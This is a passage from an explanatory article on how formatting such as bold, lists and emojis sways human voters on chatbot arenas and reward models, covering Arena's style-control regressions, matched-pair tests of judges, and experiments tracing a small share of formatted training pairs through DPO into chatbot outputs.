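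The effect of formatting also depends on the task. When Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the French battles by type of request, one standard deviation more bold was associated with 39% higher odds of winning for advice, 35% for summaries, 27% for explanations and 15% for writing. For translations the estimate was negative, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People who ask for a translation usually want only the text, which leaves little to emphasize in bold. The estimate for bold was positive in every subject the researchers examined, from 15% in education to 64% in politics and government, but some groups were small and the order of subjects may be partly due to chance.

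The weaker association with bold in longer French conversations may be especially relevant to Showdown, whose voters are often in the middle of a conversation. But Showdown voters have seen earlier answers only from the model they were using, while the French voters had seen earlier answers from both models.

Liu (2026) tried to predict the winner of a battle from style alone, using about 98,000 usable battles from a public release of 140,000 Arena votes. The 11 style features included word count, several kinds of formatting, reading level and a score for flattery. The predictions ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Responses with more bullets won slightly less often after controlling for the other features, and flattery had no detectable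 effect.

In battles between models with similar overall win rates, style predicted the winner with a score of 58.5%, against 53% for the models' identities. These scores don't support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched and that the top of the leaderboard "has become a beauty pageant". Liu chose these pairs because their win rates were close, which guarantees that identity will be a poor predictor and makes it easy for style to do better. A score of 58.5% is also not far above guesswork. Even between evenly matched models, style may partly reflect the quality of a particular answer. However, Liu found that word count mattered much less in close battles, while paragraphs and bullets mattered more, which is a reason not to treat every formatting effect as a length effect.

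### How carefully voters read

There appear to be no published data on how long Showdown or Arena voters spend reading, or on how often they check facts before voting. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) pointed to the lack of research on ordinary voters' incentives and behavior, and considered what would happen if some voted at random. Random votes would pull every style coefficient towards zero, so apathy could hide a preference for formatting but couldn't create one. Hasty votes, however, could give layout more weight, because voters can see headers and bold at a glance but have to read to find a mistake.

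The closest data on reading time comes from Huang and colleagues, who counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. After this check and other filters, they kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes in their first round, but they did not report how many votes the time check alone removed. They also included 102 battles with one off-topic answer as attention checks, and voters passed 100 of them. So the voters were paying attention, but an off-topic answer is much easier to notice than a wrong date or dosage.

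The French votes give a less flattering picture of voters. Compar:IA lets voters attach reasons to a vote, and in Chen and colleagues' sample they chose "clear formatting" almost as often as "useful" or "complete". When a stored text appeared all at once, voters were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete than when they watched it being written, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The text was the same in both cases, so fact-checking can't explain the difference. Voters choose these reasons along with their vote and may use them to justify a choice they have already made. Someone who prefers the answer with better formatting could likewise sincerely report that it was more complete.

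## How Arena changed its adjustments in 2025 and 2026

Style control began as an option on September 10, 2024, when the site's operators added a "Style Control" button that adjusted the overall ranking or the one for hard prompts, according to posts on X copied by LunarCrush, a social media tracker. They then announced some new results with and without the adjustment. In October 2024, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia had trained with a reward model, fell from ninth to 26th with the adjustment. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to third.

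Over the next two years the operators had to decide what else to adjust for, and on which leaderboards. The regression can adjust for anything the site can count, whether or not it contributes to an answer's quality, so they couldn't use statistics to decide. In Arena-Rank, LMArena calls all such added variables "contextual features".

### Emojis and tone

Arena first extended its adjustments in April 2025. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and suspected that emojis and tone might sway voters as much as layout did. They added a count of the emojis in each model's answers and a label for tone. To get the label, they gave the whole conversation to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, and told it to classify the chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive", ignoring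 the user's messages and how cheerful or grim the subject was.

The table compares some of their coefficients with those from 2024. The last column comes from a second regression without length and markdown.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 | April 2025, emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | – |
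| Emojis | – | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 | −0.046 |

The estimated effect of emojis is almost zero. If the researchers scaled the emoji count like the other style features, an answer one unit ahead on emojis loses less than one rating point. A unit may be small, because many answers contain no emojis. For example, if only one of the two answers has emojis in one battle out of ten, and neither does in the rest, the answer with emojis would be about three units ahead and would still lose only two points.

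This doesn't prove that voters ignore emojis. Both regressions include tone, and Gemini assigned the tone labels from text that included the emojis. If a row of party poppers makes an answer sound enthusiastic and wins it votes, the regression can attribute those votes to the "very positive" label. The emoji count also combines check marks used as bullets with smileys that convey tone. If voters like one use and dislike the other, the two effects could cancel out. A regression with emojis but no tone labels would have helped with the first problem, and counting emojis at the start of lines separately would have helped with the second.

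With all the adjustments applied, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena had complained that month, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this Maverick for human preference. The emoji coefficient is far too small to have moved any of the three models much. Length, at about 41 points per unit, probably accounted for most of the changes.

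Tone looks more important in the raw results than in the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of 98 points, but the coefficients for the two tones differ by only 0.054, or about 9 points. Chen, Chiang and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the labels, so the true figure could be higher, but even three times as much would leave most of the 98 points unexplained. Newer models are probably both better and more cheerful, which would explain much of the raw advantage. Length and markdown also explain some of it, since the gap between the two coefficients rises to 0.088 when the regression leaves them out.

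Very negative answers beat neutral ones too, 54% of the time. The researchers suggest that these were often replies to requests such as "Roast me". Adjusting for tone in such cases would take credit away from a model for doing what the user asked.

### The exemption for search

Search Arena is a separate competition for models that search the web and cite their sources. It opened in March 2025, and its ranking joined the site's main leaderboards on August 6. On August 26, the operators announced in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. They made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while they studied those effects.

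The announcement contained no figures, and its explanation is incomplete. Search can differ from chat and still be adjusted for style, because a regression fitted to search votes would produce its own style coefficients. The difference becomes a problem if one coefficient can't describe different kinds of search, or if what looks like style in chat is closer to substance in search.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 12,652 search votes that came out two months before the exemption, offers some evidence for both. It estimated a length coefficient of 0.334 for search, higher than the 0.238 for chat, although the typical length gap between answers may differ between the two. The coefficient was only 0.156 for simple factual lookups, where answers averaged 168 words, against 393 for requests for analysis. People who ask for a simple fact presumably have little use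 for a longer answer. A single length adjustment would therefore penalize long answers to factual questions too heavily and other long answers too lightly.

Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209. Each citation has to support a claim, so an answer with more citations will tend to be longer, and an adjustment for length may penalize a model for citing sources.

However, voters may have been rewarding the presence of citations rather than the evidence they provided. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims, each paired with the page it cited. The model then judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. One would expect such similar coefficients if voters seldom open the links and treat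 citations as a sign of care, as they might treat headers and bullets.

With only 800 conversations, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of citation. Any sorting mistakes by the language model would also have brought the two coefficients closer together. With the number of citations held equal, voters did slightly favor answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow and slightly disfavor those that cited Wikipedia. In the losing answers that the researchers read, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or, for news questions, out of date.

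Citation style seems to have mattered less than the number of citations. In an April 2025 post based on the first 7,000 votes, Arena reported that standardizing citation styles had a minimal effect on the rankings. The main findings in both analyses concern length and sources, so they reveal little about whether search users like headers and bold text more or less than chat users do.

### Left-hand answers and familiar companies

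In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two models drawn at random. On May 12 it started counting votes from these battles, which came from longer conversations with harder prompts and more coding. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena described both biases as new.

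Arena corrected both by adding columns to the regression for text, vision, search and documents. One column marks whether a battle came from a direct chat, and its coefficient measures the advantage of the left-hand position in those battles. The other marks a match with the company behind the earlier turns. In simplified form, where A is the model on the left:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + style terms + p × direct chat + c × company match)

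The direct-chat value is 1 for the converted chats and 0 for all other battles. The company match is presumably 1 if only A comes from the earlier company, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Arena didn't publish the coefficients. If the left-hand answer won 53% of battles between equally strong models, for example, p would be 0.12, equivalent to a 21-point lead.

The left-hand position is easy to call a bias because moving an answer to the other side of the screen doesn't change its words, layout or usefulness. Headers, however, are part of the answer, stay with it outside the arena, and may help a reader find something.

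The company match is a less obvious case. A model that takes over a chat from another model by the same company may keep to the same terms and conventions, and a user could reasonably prefer the more consistent reply. But in everyday use each model mostly continues its own conversations, so each would have this advantage with its own users. In a converted chat, only the company whose model the user had been talking to can have it. Scale AI had included a similar term for familiarity in Showdown.

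Both effects are also easier to measure than the effect of formatting. Arena draws the two models at random, so whether a model matches the earlier company is largely random, and presumably so is the side it appears on. Header counts aren't randomly assigned, so the position coefficient is much closer to an experimental result than a header coefficient is.

The two corrections probably affect the rankings differently. If every model appears on the left about half the time, the left-hand advantage roughly cancels out, and correcting for it mainly removes noise. The company advantage doesn't cancel out, because companies with many direct-chat users supply more of the earlier turns. Without a correction, a company's popularity in direct chat would raise its models' ratings.

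An earlier data release contained some evidence of the company effect. From May 2025, visitors could continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both received the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to late July 2025, shows that Gemini models did worse after the first vote, but much less so when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The same comparison gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. If the advantage still varies this much between companies, a single coefficient will correct too little for some and too much for others.

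### Current practice

Style control probably became the default on the text leaderboard between late April and mid-July 2025. In their April post on tone, Chen, Chiang and colleagues still used "overall" for the unadjusted ranking. Arena's log of changes to its methods starts on July 14 and has no entry for the switch. By August 26 the adjusted ranking seems to have been the norm, since Arena made an exception to it for search.

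The adjusted text ranking still appears to be the default. LLM Reference, a site that copies Arena's published scores, labeled it the "default view" in October 2026. Earlier that year, in *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti noted that a Gemini model in the top ten on Arena's website was missing from the downloadable data on Hugging Face. The user found that the style-controlled file was out of date, and Arena's maintainer updated it.

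*Arena Leaderboard Dataset* (2026) lists ten leaderboards. Arena publishes four of them (text, vision, search and documents) both with and without style control. The other six, which rank web development and the generation and editing of images and video, have one version each. Arena had logged no change to search's unadjusted default by late October 2026.

The features Arena adjusts for seem to have changed little since 2024. Chen, Chiang and colleagues planned to add tone to every category of the leaderboard, but there is no sign that it became part of the standard adjustment. In July 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations with token and markdown counts for style control, but no data on emojis or tone. It also reported that the style coefficients had been fairly stable. They may have risen slightly after September 2025, when Arena began removing votes from users whose voting looked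 arbitrary.

Arena publishes adjusted and unadjusted text rankings but doesn't appear to publish a regular comparison of them. The adjusted scores are close enough together that the two rankings could differ considerably. On October 22, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was first with 1,517 points and GPT-6.1 Sol was 27th with 1,480. That 37-point gap is smaller than the 41 points that one unit of length was worth in April 2025. One unit on each of the three markdown features was together worth 11 points, enough to lift the 16th model above the ninth if nothing else changed.

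Ranks are also more sensitive to small changes in score than they were in 2024, when models with similar ratings shared a rank. Published ranks now follow the order of the scores, so Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder were ranked second and third although their scores were the same to one decimal place. These calculations assume that voters respond to style as they did in 2025 and that leading models still differ in length and formatting. If the models now write more alike, the two rankings will be closer.

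## Reward models tested on answers that differ only in formatting

In arena votes, the effect of formatting is hard to separate from differences in content. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a pair of answers that differ only in formatting, from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. The prompt asked for the category of a news headline about a Banksy exhibition, and both models answered "Arts & Culture". GPT-4 preferred the answer in bold, although the bold covered the whole answer and so did not make any part of it stand out.

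In a 2024 study, the same researchers made pairs of answers with the same content but different formatting to measure how reward models and AI judges respond to formatting. Later work has copied or adapted their method.

### Removing one pattern at a time

Zhang and colleagues took prompts from arena conversations and had seven small open models answer them. For each formatting or wording pattern (bold, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative phrases such as "Sure"), they picked 200 answers that contained it and removed only that pattern. Each judge then compared the original with the stripped version. Reward models score each answer separately, so the version with the higher score counted as the winner.

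The format win rate counts a tie as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs, judged 19% to be ties and preferred the plain version in 1%, so its format win rate is 80 + 9.5 = 89.5%.

| Judge | Type | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained to compare answers | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
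| Pairwise-model | Model trained to compare answers | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model that scores several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | Standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX, retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr | Chat model trained directly on preference pairs | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

Zephyr doesn't output scores, so the researchers scored each answer by how much more likely Zephyr was to write it than the same model was before preference training.

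The paper's breakdown of wins, ties and losses doesn't always match these figures. For lists, it implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo, which changes little, but 82% for Zephyr, which would mean a strong preference instead of none. This makes Zephyr's list result too unreliable to use. With 200 pairs, the margin of error near 50% is about 7 points either way, so ArmoRM's results for lists and emojis are consistent with no preference.

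All seven judges scored the same pairs, but their win rates for emojis range from 15% to 97%. If they were all responding to how useful the emojis were, they should have agreed much more, so the differences must come largely from how developers built and trained each judge. Bold comes closest to being preferred by all the judges, with a win rate of 77.5% or higher for six of the seven.

The spread also means that a model's result for one feature is a poor guide to its result for another. ArmoRM was neutral on lists but almost always chose bold. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained on data meant to counter several biases other than formatting. The retraining lowered the preference for bold by 18 points and raised the preference for lists by more than 15.

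Ties matter when comparing an AI judge with a reward model, because one that often ties and one that never does can both average 70% or 80% in favor of lists. GPT-4 Turbo tied on 53% of the list pairs, chose the list in 44.5% and chose the plain version in 2.5%. OffsetBias had no ties and chose the plain version in 16% of pairs.

An AI judge receives both versions together and can compare their content, whereas a reward model scores each version separately. The reward model may be treating bold as a sign of a careful answer, with no way to check that the plain version is equally careful. The test therefore doesn't show whether a reward model uses formatting as evidence of quality or simply gives points for it. The first explanation is less plausible for GPT-4 Turbo, at least for bold, because it had both versions with identical words and still called only 19% of pairs a tie.

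A preference for formatting such as bold text does harm only when it outweighs a difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 changed its verdict this way. In one, the prompt asked for the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred answer B until the researchers put parts of answer A in bold, after which it preferred A. The answers were close in quality, since both gave the correct length of about 148.5 meters and B was better only in its more formal notation. Two selected examples also don't show how often such reversals happen.

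### Formatting in preference data

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often each pattern appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of four existing datasets. Each cell gives the percentage of preferred answers with the pattern, then the percentage of rejected answers with it.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | People | 7.6 / 4.5 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.20 / 1.08 |
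| AlpacaEval | GPT-4, overall preference | 42.8 / 16.8 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.58 / 1.32 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, average of four grades | 3.2 / 2.6 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 3.17 / 2.32 |
| RLHFlow | Mixture of sources | 2.4 / 1.7 | 15.0 / 10.8 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 2.15 / 1.89 |

Bold and lists were more common in the preferred answers in every dataset. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger than people's, and that GPT-4 also favors emojis and links, which people do not. On the second point, their figures seem to show only a difference in degree. In the arena votes, emojis appeared in about 364 preferred answers and 309 rejected ones, so people leaned the same way as GPT-4, although the gap is barely larger than chance would produce and the gap for links is no clearer. Emojis were thus 18% more common in the answers people preferred than in those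 they rejected, compared with 42% for GPT-4 in AlpacaEval.

Even that comparison is unreliable, because AlpacaEval tests each of 258 models against GPT-4. When a weak model loses, GPT-4's answer is counted as preferred, and so is its usual formatting. Much of the gap between 42.8% and 16.8% for bold may reflect strong models formatting more than weak ones. Arena votes have the same problem to a lesser degree.

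The counts are more useful for showing what a reward model could learn from the data. In the RLHFlow data used to train FsfairX, preferred answers had more bold, more lists and fewer emojis than rejected ones. FsfairX's scores followed the same pattern when answers differed only in formatting. It scored the version with bold higher 95.5% of the time, the version with lists 68.5% and the version with emojis 15%.

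Even a gap as small as 2.4% against 1.7% could produce a win rate of 95.5%. Suppose that no pair in the training data had bold in both answers. Then, when one answer had bold, it won 2.40/(2.40 + 1.74), or 58%, of the time. A reward model that learned only this would add ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, to the score of any answer with bold. This bonus is modest, but nothing else differs in a matched pair, so the bold version would win every time.

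A high format win rate therefore shows that a judge favors formatting consistently, but doesn't measure how strongly. Leads can be much smaller than 0.32. In an example from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), FsfairX scored two explanations of why leaves change color. It gave −3.0312 to a long answer that had bold text and invented an "autumn hormone", and −3.0468 to a short, correct one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer's lead of 0.016 gives it a 50.4% chance of being preferred, but a win rate would count that lead the same as a lead of 3.

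*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines format bias as the markdown version's score minus the plain version's. This gap is a better measure of how much worse an answer can be and still win on formatting. Even a small gap can matter once reinforcement learning amplifies it.

### Labels based on separate criteria

GPT-4 labeled both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, but in different ways. For UltraFeedback, it graded each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average grade decided which answer was preferred. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why formatting differences are less pronounced in UltraFeedback. A judge asked only which answer is better can choose based on layout. Layout has less to do with whether an answer is truthful, and averaging limits how much one grade swayed by layout can affect the result.

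The data fit this explanation for some patterns but not others. Bold was 20% more common in UltraFeedback's preferred answers than in its rejected ones, compared with 68% in the arena votes. Exclamation marks were slightly less common in the preferred answers. But the gap for lists was 6.6 percentage points, almost the same as the 7.2 points in the arena votes. The gap for links was proportionally larger than in the other three datasets.

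ArmoRM, which also scores several qualities separately, gives similarly mixed support. It had no clear preference for lists or emojis, but it chose the answer with bold text 98% of the time. Separate scores can't help much if neat formatting raises all of them.

UltraFeedback also has different prompts from AlpacaEval, and its answers came from different models and rarely used bold. Researchers could test the explanation properly by giving one judge the same matched pairs twice, asking once for an overall preference and once for separate grades.

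### Whether 50% is the right target

Zhang and colleagues say that an unbiased reward model should have a win rate close to 50%, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also calls 50% "ideal". This assumes that the two versions are equally good. That is often reasonable for bold, because removing the asterisks leaves the same words in the same order. The assumption is harder to justify for lists, because bullets and numbers show where one item ends and the next begins.

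In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an answer about the last word ever spoken offers several scenarios, each with a label such as "Scientific Last Word:". The formatted version numbers the scenarios and bolds their labels. The plain version keeps the labels and separate paragraphs but loses the numbers, so it reads as a list with its markers removed rather than the prose someone would have written instead. A judge that picks the numbered version may only be preferring an intact list to a damaged one. Showdown's accidental test of o3 had the same weakness.

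The choice of answers also favors formatting. Every pair starts from an answer in which a model had already used the pattern, and models often use lists when they suit the content, as when a prompt asks for five countries that start with S. The test never adds bullets to an answer that a model wrote as prose, where it would be harder to justify preferring the formatted version.

Researchers can avoid damaged lists by having a language model rewrite the answer instead of stripping its formatting, but then the wording changes too. A model told to turn prose into a list might also fix a typo or drop a qualification. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that such imperfections can substantially distort estimates of what a reward model responds to. The paper's method is to have a model rewrite the answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and to compare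 the two rewrites. Because the model wrote both versions, the unintended changes it tends to make should largely cancel out.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, but they argue that a model should favor a feature about as often as people do, rather than 50% of the time. Their reward models came close to that standard on lists, where the models disagreed with people less than on any of the other four features tested. By this measure the models needed little correction, while by Zhang and colleagues' measure they would be heavily biased. Matching people is a sensible goal if people prefer lists because lists help them, but if people are only responding to appearance, a model that matches them has the same bias.

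### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues is also the closest to a repeat of the 2024 experiment on newer models. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and made a structured and an unstructured answer to each. In their example, "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood" becomes a numbered list of the same three benefits. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

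The models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, which is as high as most of the 2024 results for lists, even though the plain versions were now proper prose. The questions and the way of making the pairs both changed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show no sign that the preference had faded by 2025.

The four reward models shared a training dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, the structured answer was chosen in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate such patterns. For lists, the win rate is weak evidence of this, because a model that had learned the 65.5% preference exactly would give structure a reward bonus of about 0.64 and could choose the structured answer in every matched pair.

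Sun and colleagues also made pairs by stripping, having GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then delete only the markdown symbols. They checked 50 pairs by hand. They ran the pairs through six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, two of them from 2025, and examined the models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The features that responded most reliably to markdown were mostly in the first few layers, and one of them responded to the double asterisks around bold text in both blog posts and property listings. So these models detect the symbols before they have done much processing of the text's meaning. This doesn't show how much the symbols add to the final score, which depends on the later layers.

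RM-Bench is a benchmark with right and wrong answers in several styles. The same six models' accuracy on it was 30 to 58 points lower when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style than when the right answer did.

Other benchmarks can miss the problem. RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, has very few pairs in which only the rejected answer uses bold. Zhang and colleagues put the share at 0.13% or less in each of its four categories. Shinoda and colleagues report that FsfairX and INF-ORM, a much larger model that led RewardBench in December 2025, both scored 66.67% on pairs where the better answer had less bold. That could be two right out of three, which would be too few pairs to judge either model.

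Their results for paragraph breaks come from more pairs. FsfairX was right 93% of the time when the better answer had more breaks and 76% when it had fewer. The figures were 98% and 94% for INF-ORM, and 93% and 91% for GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters. The pairs also differ in content and length, but the results suggest that reward models still vary widely in how much they depend on layout, and that a model doesn't have to be large to depend on it less.

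*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on such biases. It also found a new bias toward the styles of particular models. Formatting may be part of such a style, but this result doesn't measure the effect of bullets separately.

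Some newer tests use real cases in which people voted against the longer or more formatted answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) drew 1,000 pairs from Arena's release of 140,000 votes. In each pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, but the voter chose the shorter one. The answers are unedited, so there are no damaged lists. However, the two answers may have equal amounts of markdown, which makes this more a test of length than of formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test can detect too strong a preference for long, formatted answers but not too weak a one.

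No one appears to have published an equivalent of the 2024 table for the reward models that leading companies use to train their chatbots. Most of the open models in these studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their results may not apply to those companies' models.

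## Training on slightly biased preference data, and attempts to remove the bias

Zhang and colleagues used matched pairs to show that many reward models favor formatting, but this test could not show how much biased data it takes to create that preference. In the second half of their study, they trained their own reward models on data they had altered by a known amount, then used those models to train chatbots. They could then trace a preference for bold or lists from a few hundred labels to the chatbots' answers.

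### A few hundred formatted pairs

The data came from UltraFeedback, which has several answers to each prompt and GPT-4's grades for each answer. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs whose grades differed by more than one point, which gave them 71,600 pairs, and removed the samples with bold or lists. A reward model could learn almost nothing about formatting from the rest. (The paper gives the 71,600 figure only for the first step. A similar deletion later in the study cost 57% of the pairs, so the base set may really have had about 31,000.)

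They then added small numbers of matched pairs in which the formatted answer was always labeled as the preferred one. They trained a new reward model on each mixture, starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model, and measured each reward model's format win rate.

| Pairs added, as a share of the base set | Bold win rate after adding bold pairs | List win rate after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
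| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

If the base set had 71,600 pairs, 0.70% of it is about 500 pairs. The model trained in batches of 128 pairs, so each batch had fewer than one of these 500 on average.

This small number of added pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair have the same words and differ only in formatting, whereas the answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways. The reward model can therefore reduce its loss on an added pair only by giving the version with asterisks or bullets a higher score. The base set has no formatted answers, so nothing in it counteracts this.

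Adding biased pairs affected lists and bold differently. About 100 list pairs raised the list win rate by 20 points, and ten times as many raised it by only another 8. The bold win rate rose slowly at first, then jumped by 22 points as the share of bold pairs increased from 0.35% to 0.70%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. When they added equal amounts of both, bold tended to dominate, so their combined mixture had 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. This mixture produced win rates of 83% for bold and 80% for lists.

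Real preference data is less consistent than these added pairs. In the RLHFlow data, for example, answers with bold text beat answers without it only about 58% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a reward model learns a perfectly consistent pattern, which is easier than learning the weaker patterns in real data.

But inconsistent data may be enough to produce a preference for formatting. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback with the formatted answers left in had win rates of 89% for bold and 92.5% for lists, higher than any of the mixtures above. The paper is unclear about whether this model's training data also included the added pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports the same two figures and describes the data as including the added pairs. If the data did not include them, GPT-4's ordinary grades were enough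 to produce the preference.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

Zhang and colleagues next used these reward models in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. DPO makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, and discourages the model from moving too far from a reference copy of itself. The language model wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair.

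They began with the Llama 3 chat model, which already formatted heavily. After DPO, it used more bold and more lists with all four reward models they tried, including the one trained without any added pairs. They conclude that removing formatted examples from a reward model's data is not enough to solve the problem. But the reward model trained without added pairs had win rates of 57.5% and 51%, close to the neutral 50%, so another preference could have caused the increase. If it favored longer answers, for example, formatting would have increased along with length.

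A reward model can also change the formatting of a chatbot's answers without further training of the chatbot, by selecting among several candidate answers. With the reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs, the share of selected answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The effect is limited because the reward model can only choose among answers the chatbot already writes.

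To compare training methods, the researchers switched to an earlier-stage version of Llama 3 that had been trained only on example answers and almost never used bold. For each method, they used the same number of prompts and the reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs. In offline DPO, the model wrote answers to all 60,000 prompts before training began. In iterative DPO, it trained on 20,000 prompts at a time, and the updated model wrote the answers for the next round. They also tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes new answers throughout training.

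| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Math problems solved (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had formatting levels similar to those of offline DPO on 60,000. The later rounds produced the gap between the two methods, and a rough calculation shows why. The starting model used bold in 0.37% of its answers. If those answers were scattered at random, only about 1.8% of prompts would have bold in any of their five answers. For the other 98%, the reward model's preference for bold can't affect which answer it chooses. This limit applies throughout offline DPO, because all its answers come from the starting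 model.

Iterative DPO overcomes the shortage of answers with bold. If about 4% of answers contain bold after the first round, about 19% of prompts in the second round have at least one such answer. The reward model can then favor bold ten times as often as in the first round, so the next version of the chatbot uses it more, and the third round offers still more chances.

By the same calculation, the difference should be smaller for lists than for bold. Lists were in 27% of answers from the beginning, so around 79% of prompts would have had at least one answer with a list to choose in the first round. As expected, iterative DPO produced only 1.2 times as many answers with lists as offline DPO, compared with 6.4 times as many with bold.

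Iterative DPO also updated the reference copy after each round. The penalty for drifting then applied to the distance from the latest version, so the model could move further from where it started. This complicates the comparison, because some of the extra bold may come from the looser limit. Repeated training also amplifies whatever else the reward model favors, as intended. The AlpacaEval win rate rose each round, from 10.2% to 20.7%, 28.3% and then 33.1%.

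Some of that improvement may come from formatting, since AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge and adjusts only for length. Scores on math and coding tests changed much less, though those tests don't measure how well a chatbot gives advice or explains things.

The study also compares its models with one that other researchers had trained from the same starting point. They too used iterative DPO, but their reward model was trained on a larger collection of ordinary preference data. Their model used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the models trained on deliberately biased data, so heavy formatting can evidently arise without anyone altering the labels.

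### Deleting formatted pairs

The simplest remedy is to delete every pair that contains formatting before training the reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered the win rates to 49% for bold and 52.5% for lists, but removed 57% of their data. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by 4 to 8 points in every category. The table compares deletion with their preferred method, which scores formatting separately.

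| Training method | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate score for bold, without reordering | 56% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Separate score for bold, with reordering | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
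| Separate score for lists, with reordering | – | 54% | 98.4% | 72.9% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Separate score for both, with reordering | 50.5% | 53% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

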